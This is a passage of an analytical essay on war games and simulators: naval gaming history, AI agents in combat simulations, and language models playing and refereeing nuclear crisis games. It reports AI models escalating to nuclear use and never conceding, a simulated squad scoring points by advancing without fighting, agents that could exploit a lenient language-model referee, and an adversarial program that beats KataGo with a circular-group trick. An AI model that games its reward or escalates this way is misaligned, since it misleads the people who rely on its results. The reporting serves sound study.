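War games have a better reputation than combat models, partly because of the Western Approaches Tactical Unit's work in the Battle of the Atlantic. The Royal Navy set up the unit in Liverpool in January 1942 under Captain Gilbert Roberts, with a staff of mostly young women from the Women's Royal Naval Service. The unit played out convoy battles on the floor of a large room, where the staff chalked the ships' tracks. Players commanding escorts looked through slits in canvas screens, so they saw only what they might have seen at sea.

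After an attack, escort commanders had been hunting outwards from the convoy because they assumed the U-boat had fired from outside it. When Roberts and his staff reconstructed real attacks, the reported sinkings made more sense if the U-boat had slipped in among the columns of merchant ships on the surface at night and fired at close range. It would then have dived and let the convoy pass over it. They designed a manoeuvre called Raspberry, in which the escorts fell back together and searched the water behind the convoy with sonar. The Navy adopted it, and the unit later trained about 5,000 officers.

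The popular claim that a game won the Battle of the Atlantic goes further than the record supports. U-boats sank more shipping in 1942, the year the Navy introduced Raspberry, than in any other year of the war, though many of those ships were sailing alone. When the balance turned in the spring of 1943, the Allies also had better radar, more escorts, long-range aircraft and decrypted German signals. The U-boats' method was not a complete secret either. Otto Kretschmer, the German captain best known for attacking from inside convoys, had been a British prisoner since March 1941.

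There is good evidence for the more modest claim that the game turned scattered reports into a drill that crews could practise. Conditions were also favourable, because convoys sailed constantly. Officers could use a new manoeuvre within weeks and report back, and Roberts could revise it. The same combination of simulated practice and frequent real correction later worked for Swift, the racing drone.

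### The Naval War College and the Pacific

American naval officers repeatedly gamed a war with Japan between the world wars. The historian Michael Vlahos has counted more than a hundred such campaign games at the US Naval War College. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded in the Pacific, later said that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikaze attacks near its end.

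That is too generous, because the games did not prepare the Navy for the range of Japan's Type 93 torpedo or for Japanese skill in fighting at night. At Savo Island in August 1942, Japanese cruisers sank four Allied heavy cruisers in one night and lost none in the battle. American submarines' torpedoes often ran too deep or failed to explode, and the Navy took until late 1943 to fix them. No game revealed these faults, and a game can hardly do so if its rules are written as though the weapon works.

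Nimitz's remark also has a statistical weakness. If officers play a war in a hundred different ways, the real war will probably resemble one of them, but nobody knows beforehand which one.

The college deserves more credit for its lessons about overall strategy. In *Winning a Future War*, Norman Friedman argues that the games helped to turn the Navy away from a quick dash across the Pacific. In the games, fleets that tried it arrived damaged and far from any dockyard, so planners came to favour a slower advance that captured island bases on the way. As with Lanchester's equations, the lesson held even though many of the numbers behind it were wrong. The games were never the Navy's only evidence, since it also tested its ideas in 21 large exercises with real ships between 1923 and 1940.

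### Two games that referees overruled

In early May 1942 the Japanese navy rehearsed its attack on Midway aboard the battleship *Yamato*. According to a book by two Japanese officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, American land-based bombers attacked the Japanese carriers during the game, and the dice roll resulted in nine hits and two sunken carriers. Admiral Matome Ugaki, the chief umpire, cut the hits to three and the sinkings to one. A month later Japan lost four carriers in the real battle.

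People usually tell this as a story of a prediction that an arrogant admiral threw away. Peter Perla, in *The Art of Wargaming*, defends the ruling. In the real battle, aircraft based on Midway did not hit a single Japanese carrier. Dive-bombers from American carriers sank all four. Ugaki's correction was therefore closer to the truth than the dice, at least about bombers from the island. (Historians also treat Fuchida with care, since Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully showed in *Shattered Sword* that he misdescribed important parts of the battle.)

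The more serious failure was that the rehearsal revealed a danger but did not ensure that commanders would guard against it. Ugaki asked what the carriers would do if an American carrier force appeared on their flank while their aircraft were attacking the island, and the carrier staff had no good answer. Admiral Yamamoto told them to keep half their aircraft armed against ships. During the battle, Admiral Nagumo began rearming that reserve for a second attack on the island before his scouts had found the Americans.

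Millennium Challenge 2002 was much larger, with about 13,500 participants and a cost of about $250 million. The US military's Joint Forces Command pitted an American force against that of an unnamed Gulf state, led by Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid interception, then struck first with a mass of missiles and small boats. In the computer simulation, the attack sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier. The controllers then restored the fleet and continued the exercise.

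Micah Zenko's 2015 history of the exercise in *War on the Rocks* complicates the usual story of cheating. Refloating the ships was defensible, because thousands of troops were waiting to carry out live parts of the exercise and stopping would have wasted their time. The controllers' later restrictions on how Van Riper could use his air defences and oppose landings are harder to defend, and he stepped down from command in protest. The command later conceded in its own report that these restrictions had scripted the outcome.

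The exercise is only weak evidence that small boats can sink an American fleet, because the number of missiles that got through came from one run of a combat model whose accuracy nobody had established. A run in which the fleet survived would also have been weak evidence that it was safe. The exercise is better evidence that a determined opponent will try things the planners had not considered, and that an organisation trying to demonstrate a new doctrine may not want to learn about them.

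### The Gulf War and Kyiv

Few forecasts of whole wars are precise enough to score. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution used a combat model to estimate roughly 3,300 to 16,000 American casualties, including about 1,000 to 4,100 dead. About 150 Americans were killed in action and under 500 were wounded, so even his lowest estimate of total casualties was about five times too high. The political scientist John Mearsheimer came closer. In a newspaper article that February, he predicted victory in less than a week with fewer than 1,000 American dead, and the ground war lasted 100 hours.

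In early February 2022, according to Fox News, General Mark Milley told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full Russian invasion. Russian forces never took the city and had left the surrounding region by early April. American intelligence had correctly predicted the invasion, but Scott Berrier, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March that he had been wrong to doubt the Ukrainians' will to fight.

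Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi and colleagues (2022), in a study for the British institute RUSI, put the Russian advantage in troops north of Kyiv at 12 to 1. Under the square law, with equally good soldiers, that makes the attackers 144 times as strong. If they had attacked in twelve equal groups, one after another, they would still have been 12 times as strong. The attack failed for reasons the equation leaves out, including Ukrainian artillery, poor Russian preparation and supply, and the defenders' determination.

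Forecasters overrated the Iraqi army and underrated the Ukrainian one, so no standard correction, such as halving every estimate of the defender's strength, would have fixed both errors. In each case they could count the tanks but could not measure how well or how stubbornly people would fight.

### Getting more from one battle

Simulating a real battle can sometimes reveal more than the battle does by itself. On 26 February 1991, an American armoured cavalry regiment fought part of Iraq's Republican Guard in a sandstorm near a map line called 73 Easting. One troop, under Captain H. R. McMaster, destroyed dozens of Iraqi vehicles in 23 minutes and lost none of its own.

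Researchers working for the Defense Department then reconstructed the battle on a computer. They interviewed the crews, surveyed the wrecks in place, and used radio recordings to work out the timing. This gave them a better record of where vehicles moved and fired than existed for any earlier battle.

Stephen Biddle used the battle to study why the coalition lost so few people in the war, about one in 3,000 by his count (*Victory Misunderstood*, 1996). One explanation was better technology, such as the thermal sights that let American gunners see through the sand. Another was Iraqi mistakes. The Iraqis had not dug their tanks in properly, and their outposts had failed to warn the main force. Both factors were present in the battle, so the battle alone could not separate their effects.

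In simulation, Biddle could change American technology and Iraqi mistakes separately. American losses rose sharply when he removed either the Americans' technical advantages or the Iraqis' mistakes. He concluded that neither alone was enough to explain the low American losses, and that the mistakes had hurt the Iraqis far more against the new weapons than they would have against older ones.

Lee's argument about "practice invasions" leaves out this kind of learning. One real trial, recorded in enough detail, can be the basis for many simulated ones, and an agent could run far more of them than Biddle did. But only the run that copied history could be checked against the real battle. The results of the altered runs depend on the simulator's rules for situations that did not occur. They are most believable when engineers understand the physics of the change, such as removing a thermal sight,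 and less believable for a change such as giving the Iraqis a better commander.

### AI agents in combat simulators

Researchers are now training agents in similar simulators, but the results so far are well behind those in commercial games. In *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, Black and Darken (2025) write that reinforcement learning in combat simulations for war-gaming "has yet to surpass the performance of human or hard-coded agents". They cite studies from 2020 to 2024 in which agents did well on small maps and poorly on larger ones.

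In the researchers' own system, a learning program chooses where each group of three units should go, and fixed rules written by people control how the units move and shoot. Over five training runs, this hybrid averaged a score of 490 against the purely rule-based agent, which averaged about zero against itself. An agent that learned to control every unit averaged −603. The hybrid's margin ranged from 13 to 692 across runs, and each test used the same random seed as the training, so the scores may partly reflect familiar scenarios.

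Pure learning probably failed here more because the agents had too little practice than because of anything particular to war. They trained for 10 million steps and were still improving when training stopped. The champion Generals.io agent trained for some 41 billion turns, about 4,000 times as many. *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Palma, Santos and Dias, 2025) also reports promising results from an AlphaZero-style program after little training. With more computing power, such agents may well outperform the human-written rules.

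Black and Darken's simulator, Atlatl, is deliberately simple so that experiments run quickly. In the game that Palma and colleagues use, the group with the lower combined strength always loses its strongest unit. An agent could master either one and still learn very little about fighting a real war.

Other simulators are more detailed. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents an open program for long-range air combat that runs a duel about 104 times faster than real time. Its aircraft follow a flight model widely used by engineers. But Sun and Tan say that its modeling of electronic warfare, communications, terrain that hides aircraft, weather and detailed countermeasures is incomplete, and these often decide a long-range fight. They checked the missiles with one simulated shot at a target flying straight, which they describe as a sanity check, and the shot's original trajectory records are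 missing.

In one of their experiments, an agent trained only on a simulated F-16 won 80% of its fights in a simulated F-22 when the software that turned its commands into control movements was set up for the F-22. It won none when the software kept the F-16's settings. The agent's tactics were the same in both tests.

AGAMOTTO, a US Army project, aims to help small-unit leaders in the few hours they have to plan. In *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026) trained a squad of about ten simulated soldiers to destroy an enemy squad in a digital copy of a training village at Fort Irwin, California. Training finished within the six-hour limit, but none of the five versions met his standard for success. In three of them, the squad killed nobody and lost nobody.

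Corbett suspects that the agents settled too early on a mediocre approach. His scoring rules may have encouraged this by rewarding the squad for moving towards the enemy. The squad earned 5 points for destroying the enemy, 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed and 0.002 for every decision that brought it closer. Over 5,000 decisions, it could earn as much as 10 points by walking towards the enemy without firing a shot. The three versions in which the squad neither killed nor lost anybody averaged around 8 points.

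Corbett reports no comparison between the simulator and live soldiers. The simulated soldiers also cannot take cover inside buildings or call for artillery, both of which would matter in a village. He thinks the simulator could still help a leader estimate movement times and firing ranges, and that training might produce better agents if it started from the leader's own plan. Testing the simulator against live soldiers looks feasible, because real units already fight mock battles at Fort Irwin.

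*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write plans for air attacks and then tests the plans in a simulator called ACTS. Dividing the planning among several specialised agents raised the success rate from 72% to 86% with the opponent held fixed. ACTS is two-dimensional and each battle lasts at most 20 simulated seconds, though the paper calls the testing "high-fidelity". The paper leaves detecting deception for future work.

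The only check from outside the simulator is a ranking of seven plans by human experts. The experts' ranking matched the simulator's except that the top two plans were reversed. Huang and colleagues take this difference as a sign that experts cannot replace simulation. But the simulator's ranking could equally be the wrong one, and finding out would require a real battle or a realistic exercise.

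They also tested seven plans against three versions of the enemy's software. One plan succeeded 62% of the time against the first version, 90% against the second and 53% against the third. A commander would want to know which version behaves most like the real enemy, but ACTS contains no information about that.

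## Can a simulator predict how a human opponent will respond?

A commander choosing a simulated enemy to test a plan against needs some idea of how the real one makes decisions. Physics can predict a missile's flight, but it is little help in predicting an enemy leader, who acts on beliefs that outsiders cannot see. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American analysts took the country's evasiveness about its weapons as a sign that it still had chemical and biological ones. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an FBI interrogator that he had worried about looking weak to Iran, a concern that satellite pictures of Iraqi factories could not show.

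An opponent's response also depends on its domestic politics. When Argentina's military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, they did not expect Britain to fight for them. But the British government might not have survived accepting the loss, and it sent a fleet. Morale is just as hard to measure, and many forecasts overestimated Iraq's army in 1991 and underestimated Ukraine's in 2022.

People can also exploit a prediction about themselves. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies knew that the Germans expected an attack near Calais. The Allies encouraged this belief with dummy equipment and double agents, and German divisions waited at Calais for weeks after the real landing. An enemy who knew how an agent modelled him could mislead it in the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists AI systems' vulnerability to clever manipulation as one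 of the dangers of relying on them in a crisis.

### Self-play and other people's habits

An agent can sometimes do without predicting its opponent. In a two-player contest where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, some strategy guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent. The attacker's coin toss between the good road and the bad road was an example. Self-play can find such strategies, which helps explain how DeepNash beat people at Stratego without training on human games.

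The guarantee no longer holds with more players, or when both sides can gain or lose together. A driver who practised only among copies of himself might learn to drive on the left, which would work among the copies but fail in a country where people drive on the right. War is partly like this, since even enemies usually want to avoid mutual destruction, and each side needs signals and limits that the other will recognise.

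The board game Diplomacy shows how much this matters. Seven players command the European powers of 1901, write their orders in secret and reveal them together. All units are equally strong, so a player can hardly advance without another player's help. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory presented DORA, a program that learned to play a version without conversation, using no human data.

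A turn in Diplomacy offers more than 10²⁰ combinations of orders, too many to examine one by one, so DORA uses one network to propose a short list of orders and another to estimate how good each position is for each player. It looks for an equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own orders. Then it tries orders from outside the list and adds any that would improve a player's result against the others' equilibrium play. The results train both networks, much as in AlphaZero.

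DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, its results depended on which programs it played against. A lone DORA among six programs trained on human games got less than an equal share of the points, and one of those programs among six DORAs got hardly any. Each played well only under its own conventions. Bakhtin and Wu's group concluded that self-play alone may not be enough for superhuman play in Diplomacy.

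Cicero, which the same laboratory announced in 2022, started from records of how people played 125,261 online games. About 40,000 of those games included conversation, with nearly 13 million messages in total. Cicero uses the board and the conversation so far to predict what every player will do. It then chooses its own orders and the ones it will try to get its partner to give. A language model, a program trained to continue text plausibly, writes messages that fit those plans, and filters remove messages that make no sense or reveal too much.

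To keep its planning close to human habits, Cicero looks for the probabilities π over its possible orders that maximise

expected score − λ × *D*(π, τ)

Here τ gives the probability that a person would choose each order in the same position, and *D* measures how far π departs from those probabilities. With λ = 0 this is ordinary planning with no human data, and with a very large λ the program just imitates people. Intermediate values let it improve on human play while remaining comprehensible to human partners.

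Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. It averaged 25.8% of the points, where an equal share would be 14.3%, and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. Diplodocus, a related program that plays without messages, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Two versions of it each averaged a higher score than anyone who had played more than two games.

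Cicero's skill at handling people is less clear than its skill at the game. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen further games and reported in 2024 that it consistently outplayed its human opponents, mostly through its orders, but had difficulty with deception and persuasion.

Still, Cicero is good evidence that a program can predict human rivals well enough to beat them, given enough records of people in the same situation. Its developers had records of about 1,300 games for every interstate war fought between 1816 and 2007. A superhuman agent could also learn from memoirs, archives and intercepted messages, which contain far more information about how leaders decide than a list of wars does. But all of Cicero's data came from one game with fixed rules, while the archives cover conflicts that took place under many different conditions.

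### Opponents that self-play never met

Self-play can leave a program with exploitable weaknesses even in Go, where it should be safest because the two players have no shared interests. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

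The attacking program is weak enough at Go that amateurs can beat it. It lets KataGo surround some of its stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo misjudges such circular groups and does not defend them until it is too late. Good players rarely build these positions, so KataGo had seldom encountered them in self-play. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

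KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own, training a new attacker against each defended program.

| Defence | Fresh attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions of the known kind | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and defence | 81% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

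The defences helped against existing attacks. Most of the new attacks were still variations on the circular group, so the programs had learned to recognise examples of the trick without fully correcting the flaw in their play.

This is only a limited warning for a superhuman agent, because the attacker found the weakness by playing an enormous number of games against a frozen copy of KataGo. Generals have no copy of an enemy to practise on, and a human army facing the agent wouldn't have one either unless it stole the program. But once somebody has found a weakness, using it takes very little practice, as Pelrine demonstrated.

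### Averages and individuals

The most ambitious attempt to build a general model of human behaviour from data is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned a language model on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not seen better than older models designed for that task. It also handled moderate changes to the experiments, such as a new cover story or a third option added to a two-option gambling task.

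Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University tested Centaur with a more drastic change. They replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to give the same answer every time. A person would obey, but Centaur often still predicted the choices people make under the original instructions. It had evidently learned patterns in the answers that it could use without understanding the task. This could be a problem in war, because an enemy's orders can change overnight while everything else about him looks the same.

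Other researchers model particular people. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered questions as each person would. On a standard survey of attitudes, the model matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. The figure was 66% in economic games, which are closer to conflict because they involve trust and fairness towards a stranger.

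Peng, Toubia and colleagues at Columbia University (2025) ran a harder test. They built "digital twins" of people from each person's answers to about 500 questions, then put both the twins and the people through 19 new studies. The correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they modeled averaged about 0.2. Squared, that means the twins accounted for about 4% of the differences between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's did, which is a problem for anyone trying to model an unusual leader.

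Even a very good model of behaviour is more useful for predicting crowds than one leader. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 10,000 conscripts a 70% chance of obeying a call-up, and they decide independently. The number who obey will very probably be between 6,900 and 7,100. If the same model correctly gives an enemy president a 70% chance of backing down, a plan that depends on the president doing so has a 30% chance of failing. Checking the president's 70% figure would also require observing many similar presidents in similar crises.

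Leaders under stress may act in ways that their record makes unlikely. In September 1962, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because the risk looked too great and, as far as they knew, the Soviets had never placed any outside their own territory. The first missiles had already arrived. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later argued that his analysts had understood the situation better than Khrushchev had. He may well have been right, since Khrushchev had to remove the missiles. But a planner needs to predict what the other side will do, even when it is about to make a mistake.

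*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* relays a related warning that, in the crisis that followed, an AI system that assumed both sides would act rationally might have made errors that American and Soviet officials avoided. A superhuman agent need not assume this, but it would still have to work out which kind of irrationality to expect.

### Language models as players

Human war games often avoid having to predict the enemy. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes the International Crisis War Game, in which experts on nuclear and cyber matters play a national security cabinet for three hours. Researchers write the adversary's moves in advance, so every team faces the same moves. This makes the teams easy to compare, but a scripted enemy cannot respond to anything clever they do.

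Language models can play an enemy that responds. Replacing people with computers in war games is an old idea with a discouraging history. The earlier version of *Human vs. Machine* (2024), a study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, notes that when the US military first tried it, play became more "rational" but also involved nuclear weapons more often.

Lamparth's group compared language models directly with people. The game, described in the later version of *Human vs. Machine* (2024), involves an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Players set rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon, then decide how to respond as the crisis develops. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's level of training. They ran the game with 107 national security experts, and separately with language models simulating teams of such experts.

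People and models agreed broadly on what to do but differed on many particular actions. The models could be more aggressive than people, and small changes in the scenario affected them strongly. When the models simulated a team's discussion, its members agreed far too readily. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. A planner could not use a simulator with that defect to learn how a cautious enemy differs from a reckless one. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

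In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but gave the models only verbal descriptions of them. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more violent one, and it informed only the side whose action it had changed.

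The table leaves each model's game against itself out of the wins but includes it in the last column.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. It mostly held back and lost in open-ended games, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a set final turn. Payne could not separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other features of those scenarios, which may have contributed.

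GPT-5.2's shift from restraint to escalation ruined its opponents' forecasts. In open-ended games, Claude's forecasts missed by only 85 points on average. In one game with a limit of 12 turns, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and wrote that GPT-5.2's earlier restraint was a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Gemini also cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before two games ended in all-out nuclear war. In one of them, Gemini's forecast was closer than the outcome suggests, because it predicted a nuclear threat and GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which an accident escalated to all-out war. Any simulator of a human leader built from his behaviour in calmer times would face the same difficulty.

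It is also doubtful that the models respond as people would. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one. According to King's College London's *shall we play a game*, Payne's own summary, opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons. There is no comparable figure for humans. In the Cuban missile crisis, however, Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy privately agreed to remove American ones from Turkey. A simulator whose leaders never concede could not reproduce that outcome. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that the scenarios were extreme and that Payne did not use the companies' most capable models.

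### Where does the escalation come from?

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected to see the same behaviour. They set up a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with AI players that could choose their own aims. The players avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In a third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and Red and Blue went to nuclear war.

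One explanation is that the objective produces the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead blame the models' training text, which they say is full of coercion and deterrence theory and has much less about de-escalation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that no training data exist for fighting a real nuclear exchange, so there is no record of one to balance the theory.

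League and Dawson admit that a few runs of each version cannot settle the matter. Their game also let players describe any move, whereas Payne's offered a menu. Both explanations could be partly true, because an instruction to win may lead a model to draw on the coercive part of its training data. Either way, whoever writes the instructions strongly influences how hostile the simulated enemy is. Those instructions set the enemy's objective, which is one of the main things a planner wants to find out about a real enemy.

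The wording of a prompt can also determine whether a model answers at all. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) presents a crisis between two invented countries to nine models and varies only the language of the prompt. The study had to present the crisis as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model that will launch missiles in a game but won't discuss launching them outside one is a doubtful guide to how a president would act, because a president knows the missiles are real.

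A simulated opponent's behavior also depends on which model plays it. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three older models. In the same set of scenarios, one model ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, while another ordered 0.90. A planner who switched from the second model to the first would see the simulated enemy order nearly four times as many of these strikes, without learning anything new about the real enemy.

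Cohen doubts that better models will solve this. In *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (2026), she argues that people bring grudges, favourites and patchy memories to a game, and that these make the game resemble real decision-making. Some of this seems fixable, since a designer can limit what a model remembers or include a grudge in its instructions. But Lamparth's simulated players described as sociopaths show that assigning a model a character does not always change how it plays, and nobody knows how much forgetting would be realistic.

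Military organisations are going ahead with tests. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 16)* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) lists a Marine Corps tournament called Mindgame, which pits service members against AI. An earlier issue, *Part 14*, lists a study of an AI-powered adversary in a NATO game about an Arctic crisis. Such contests can show whether an AI player is a strong or useful opponent, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it behaves like the enemy it represents. A program could beat every Marine in the tournament by playing in a way that no Russian or Chinese commander would, just as DORA played well by its own conventions.

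### When the referee is a language model too

In an open-ended war game, players can attempt anything they can describe, so somebody has to decide the outcome of each move, which is slow work for people. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's journal, reports that a few of the college's seminars recently used language models to speed up these decisions.

Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, objects to relying on the results. When language models both play and referee, he argues, "model language determines both what an actor attempts and what becomes simulated reality". For example, a player might write that its hackers will shut down the enemy's radar. If the referee writes that the screens go dark, the radar is off from then on, though nobody has consulted a radar, an engineer or even a combat model. The outcome depends on what sounds plausible, and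 a bad plan can sound very plausible when it is described confidently.

Small biases in the referee compound quickly. Suppose a plan needs three steps to work one after another, and each would really succeed 30% of the time. The plan would then succeed 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the time. If the referee lets each step succeed 60% of the time, the plan succeeds 0.6³, or 21.6%, of the time in simulation, which is eight times too often. Training an agent against this referee would be worse than misjudging one plan, because it would reward the agent for finding whatever descriptions the referee accepts most readily, as in the fireball problem but with words instead of movements.

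Matlin names five failures: decision laundering, adjudication opacity, role collapse, escalation-through-adjudication and failure of strategic imagination. Escalation-through-adjudication complicates the dispute over where escalation comes from, because the referee's account of events can worsen a crisis even if no player meant to. Failure of strategic imagination would matter most for untried strategies, because a referee that has learned from accounts of past wars may have no good basis for judging a plan unlike anything in them.

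He concludes that nobody should use such games to inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without a safety case, meaning a documented, auditable argument that they are safe. He thinks ordinary benchmarks cannot provide one. For now, he would use open-ended games to stress-test the language models that might influence decisions.

Many human war games would fail this strict standard. Admiral Ugaki changed the result of a dice roll on his own judgement, and the controllers of Millennium Challenge scripted its outcome. But a human umpire usually has some experience from outside the game and need not share the players' blind spots. When one language model fills every role, the player and the umpire are likely to make the same mistakes, and no one else is there to correct them.

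### The case for cheap repetition

The strongest practical argument for simulated war games is that games with human players are rarely repeatable. League and Dawson complain that most supposedly analytic war games have too few runs and controls to support the claims based on them, because expert players are expensive. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an AI incident response exercise that may take a small group twenty minutes or more. A simulated version ran in under a minute on an ordinary graphics card.

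Telling a 60% success rate from a 50% one takes 780 trials, which would occupy a group for 260 hours at twenty minutes each. A simulator that ran each trial in a minute would finish in 13 hours, and the designers could repeat the experiment the next day with a different scenario. League and Dawson want to use AI players this way, changing one feature of a game at a time. With a few hundred runs of each version, they could find out whether the objective or the available moves made their results differ from Payne's.

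Ten thousand runs can show precisely how often a language model retaliates, but not how often a person would. That precision may do harm if a reader mistakes it for accuracy. The results are still worth having, because governments are likely to consult such models in a crisis, and an enemy's government may do the same. If language models advised both sides, a game between language models would be a more realistic simulation than it is now.

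A simulator that can't predict an opponent's response can still generate varied events, and even unlikely ones can expose gaps in a plan. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes NATO experiments in which generative AI invents diplomatic or hybrid-warfare events during a game to test how allies react to political ambiguity. It also describes Gamebreaker, a DARPA programme launched in 2020 that used AI systems to look for imbalances and exploitable rules in simulations. An agent that exploits a simulator's flaws in this way helps people find and repair them.

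An agent could also look for a plan that works against many simulated opponents. How much this protects it depends on how different the opponents are. If a hundred of them come from the same few language models and none ever makes a concession, a plan can pass every test and still be useless against a leader who would have accepted a deal.

Simulated opponents are hard to compare with real ones. A language model has read about past wars, so a correct prediction of one may only be a memory. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) describes this as a heavy source of confounding in tests on past events. A fair test needs a crisis that began after the model's training data ended, and forecasts recorded before the outcome. Such crises are rare, so a model will often be replaced before there are many results to judge it by.

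## How much can an agent learn from a few real trials?

When an agent can seldom check its simulator against real events, it has to learn more from each one. Sample efficiency is how much an agent improves per trial or observation. Generals and governments have always needed it much more than AlphaZero, which had 44 million games of chess to learn from. Some of the most useful work on sample efficiency comes from people who study organisations.

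### Samples of one

March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, asked how organisations learn when they have little experience to draw on. An organisation can learn more from each event by recording it in detail and hearing more than one interpretation. It can also learn from near misses and imagined alternatives.

Near misses help an agent learn from a few trials because they are more common than disasters. Suppose two aircraft come dangerously close once in every 50 training flights, and one in 20 of these encounters ends in a collision. A thousand flights would then produce about 20 close encounters and one collision. If a new rule halved the encounters to about 10, a safety officer might notice, but a fall from one collision to none could easily be luck. To conclude from the drop in encounters that collisions will also fall, the officer has to assume that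 the same share of encounters will still end in collisions. That share can change. For example, a cockpit alarm could prevent collisions without reducing encounters.

Near misses are also ambiguous, as March and colleagues point out, because they are evidence both of danger and of a safeguard that worked. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. An analyst could count this as a warning system nearly starting a nuclear war, or as a human check that worked. One event cannot settle which interpretation is right, since nobody knows how many other officers would have passed the alarm on.

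An agent can learn more from a few trials by studying them in detail. In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up over the Mediterranean within three months. Investigators put a whole Comet fuselage in a water tank and varied the pressure inside it to simulate flights. It burst after about 3,000 flights, real and simulated, which showed that the cause was metal fatigue. A few real events and one good experiment were enough because metal of the same kind fails in much the same way each time, but nobody can run such an experiment on an alliance.

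More detail also lets more explanations fit. Two campaigns that ended differently will differ in hundreds of other ways, and a clever analyst can build a theory on any of them. A superhuman agent would be better at inventing such theories, so it would have to be stricter about discarding them. It might have an advantage over a ministry, though, because a single agent could skip some of the bargaining over how to interpret events. March and colleagues observe that an organisation needs its members to agree on an interpretation as well as to get it right, and the version everybody can accept may be wrong.

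Imagined alternatives are the easiest evidence to produce and the weakest. Biddle's altered versions of the battle of 73 Easting, for example, depended on the simulator's rules for events that never happened. Expectations can mislead in a similar way, because decision makers tend to expect too much of the option they choose. They have these hopes from the start, while the results come late and are ambiguous, so a government can grow more confident in a plan before it has learned anything about it.

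### How much information an outcome carries

People sometimes learn a rule from a single example. Someone who sees "alice" become "ECILA" will guess at once that the rule is to reverse the letters and capitalise them. *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example* attributes part of this ability to concepts the learner already has, such as "uppercase" and "reverse". As one bound on the number of such concepts, it cites an estimate that an adult knows 10,000 to 42,000 words.

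A rough calculation shows why one example can be enough. If a learner had 10,000 possible operations, there would be 100 million rules that apply one operation and then another. There are about 380 million five-letter strings of capital and small letters. If wrong rules produced such strings at random, the example would eliminate nearly all of them, because the average number that gave "ECILA" by luck would be only about 0.25.

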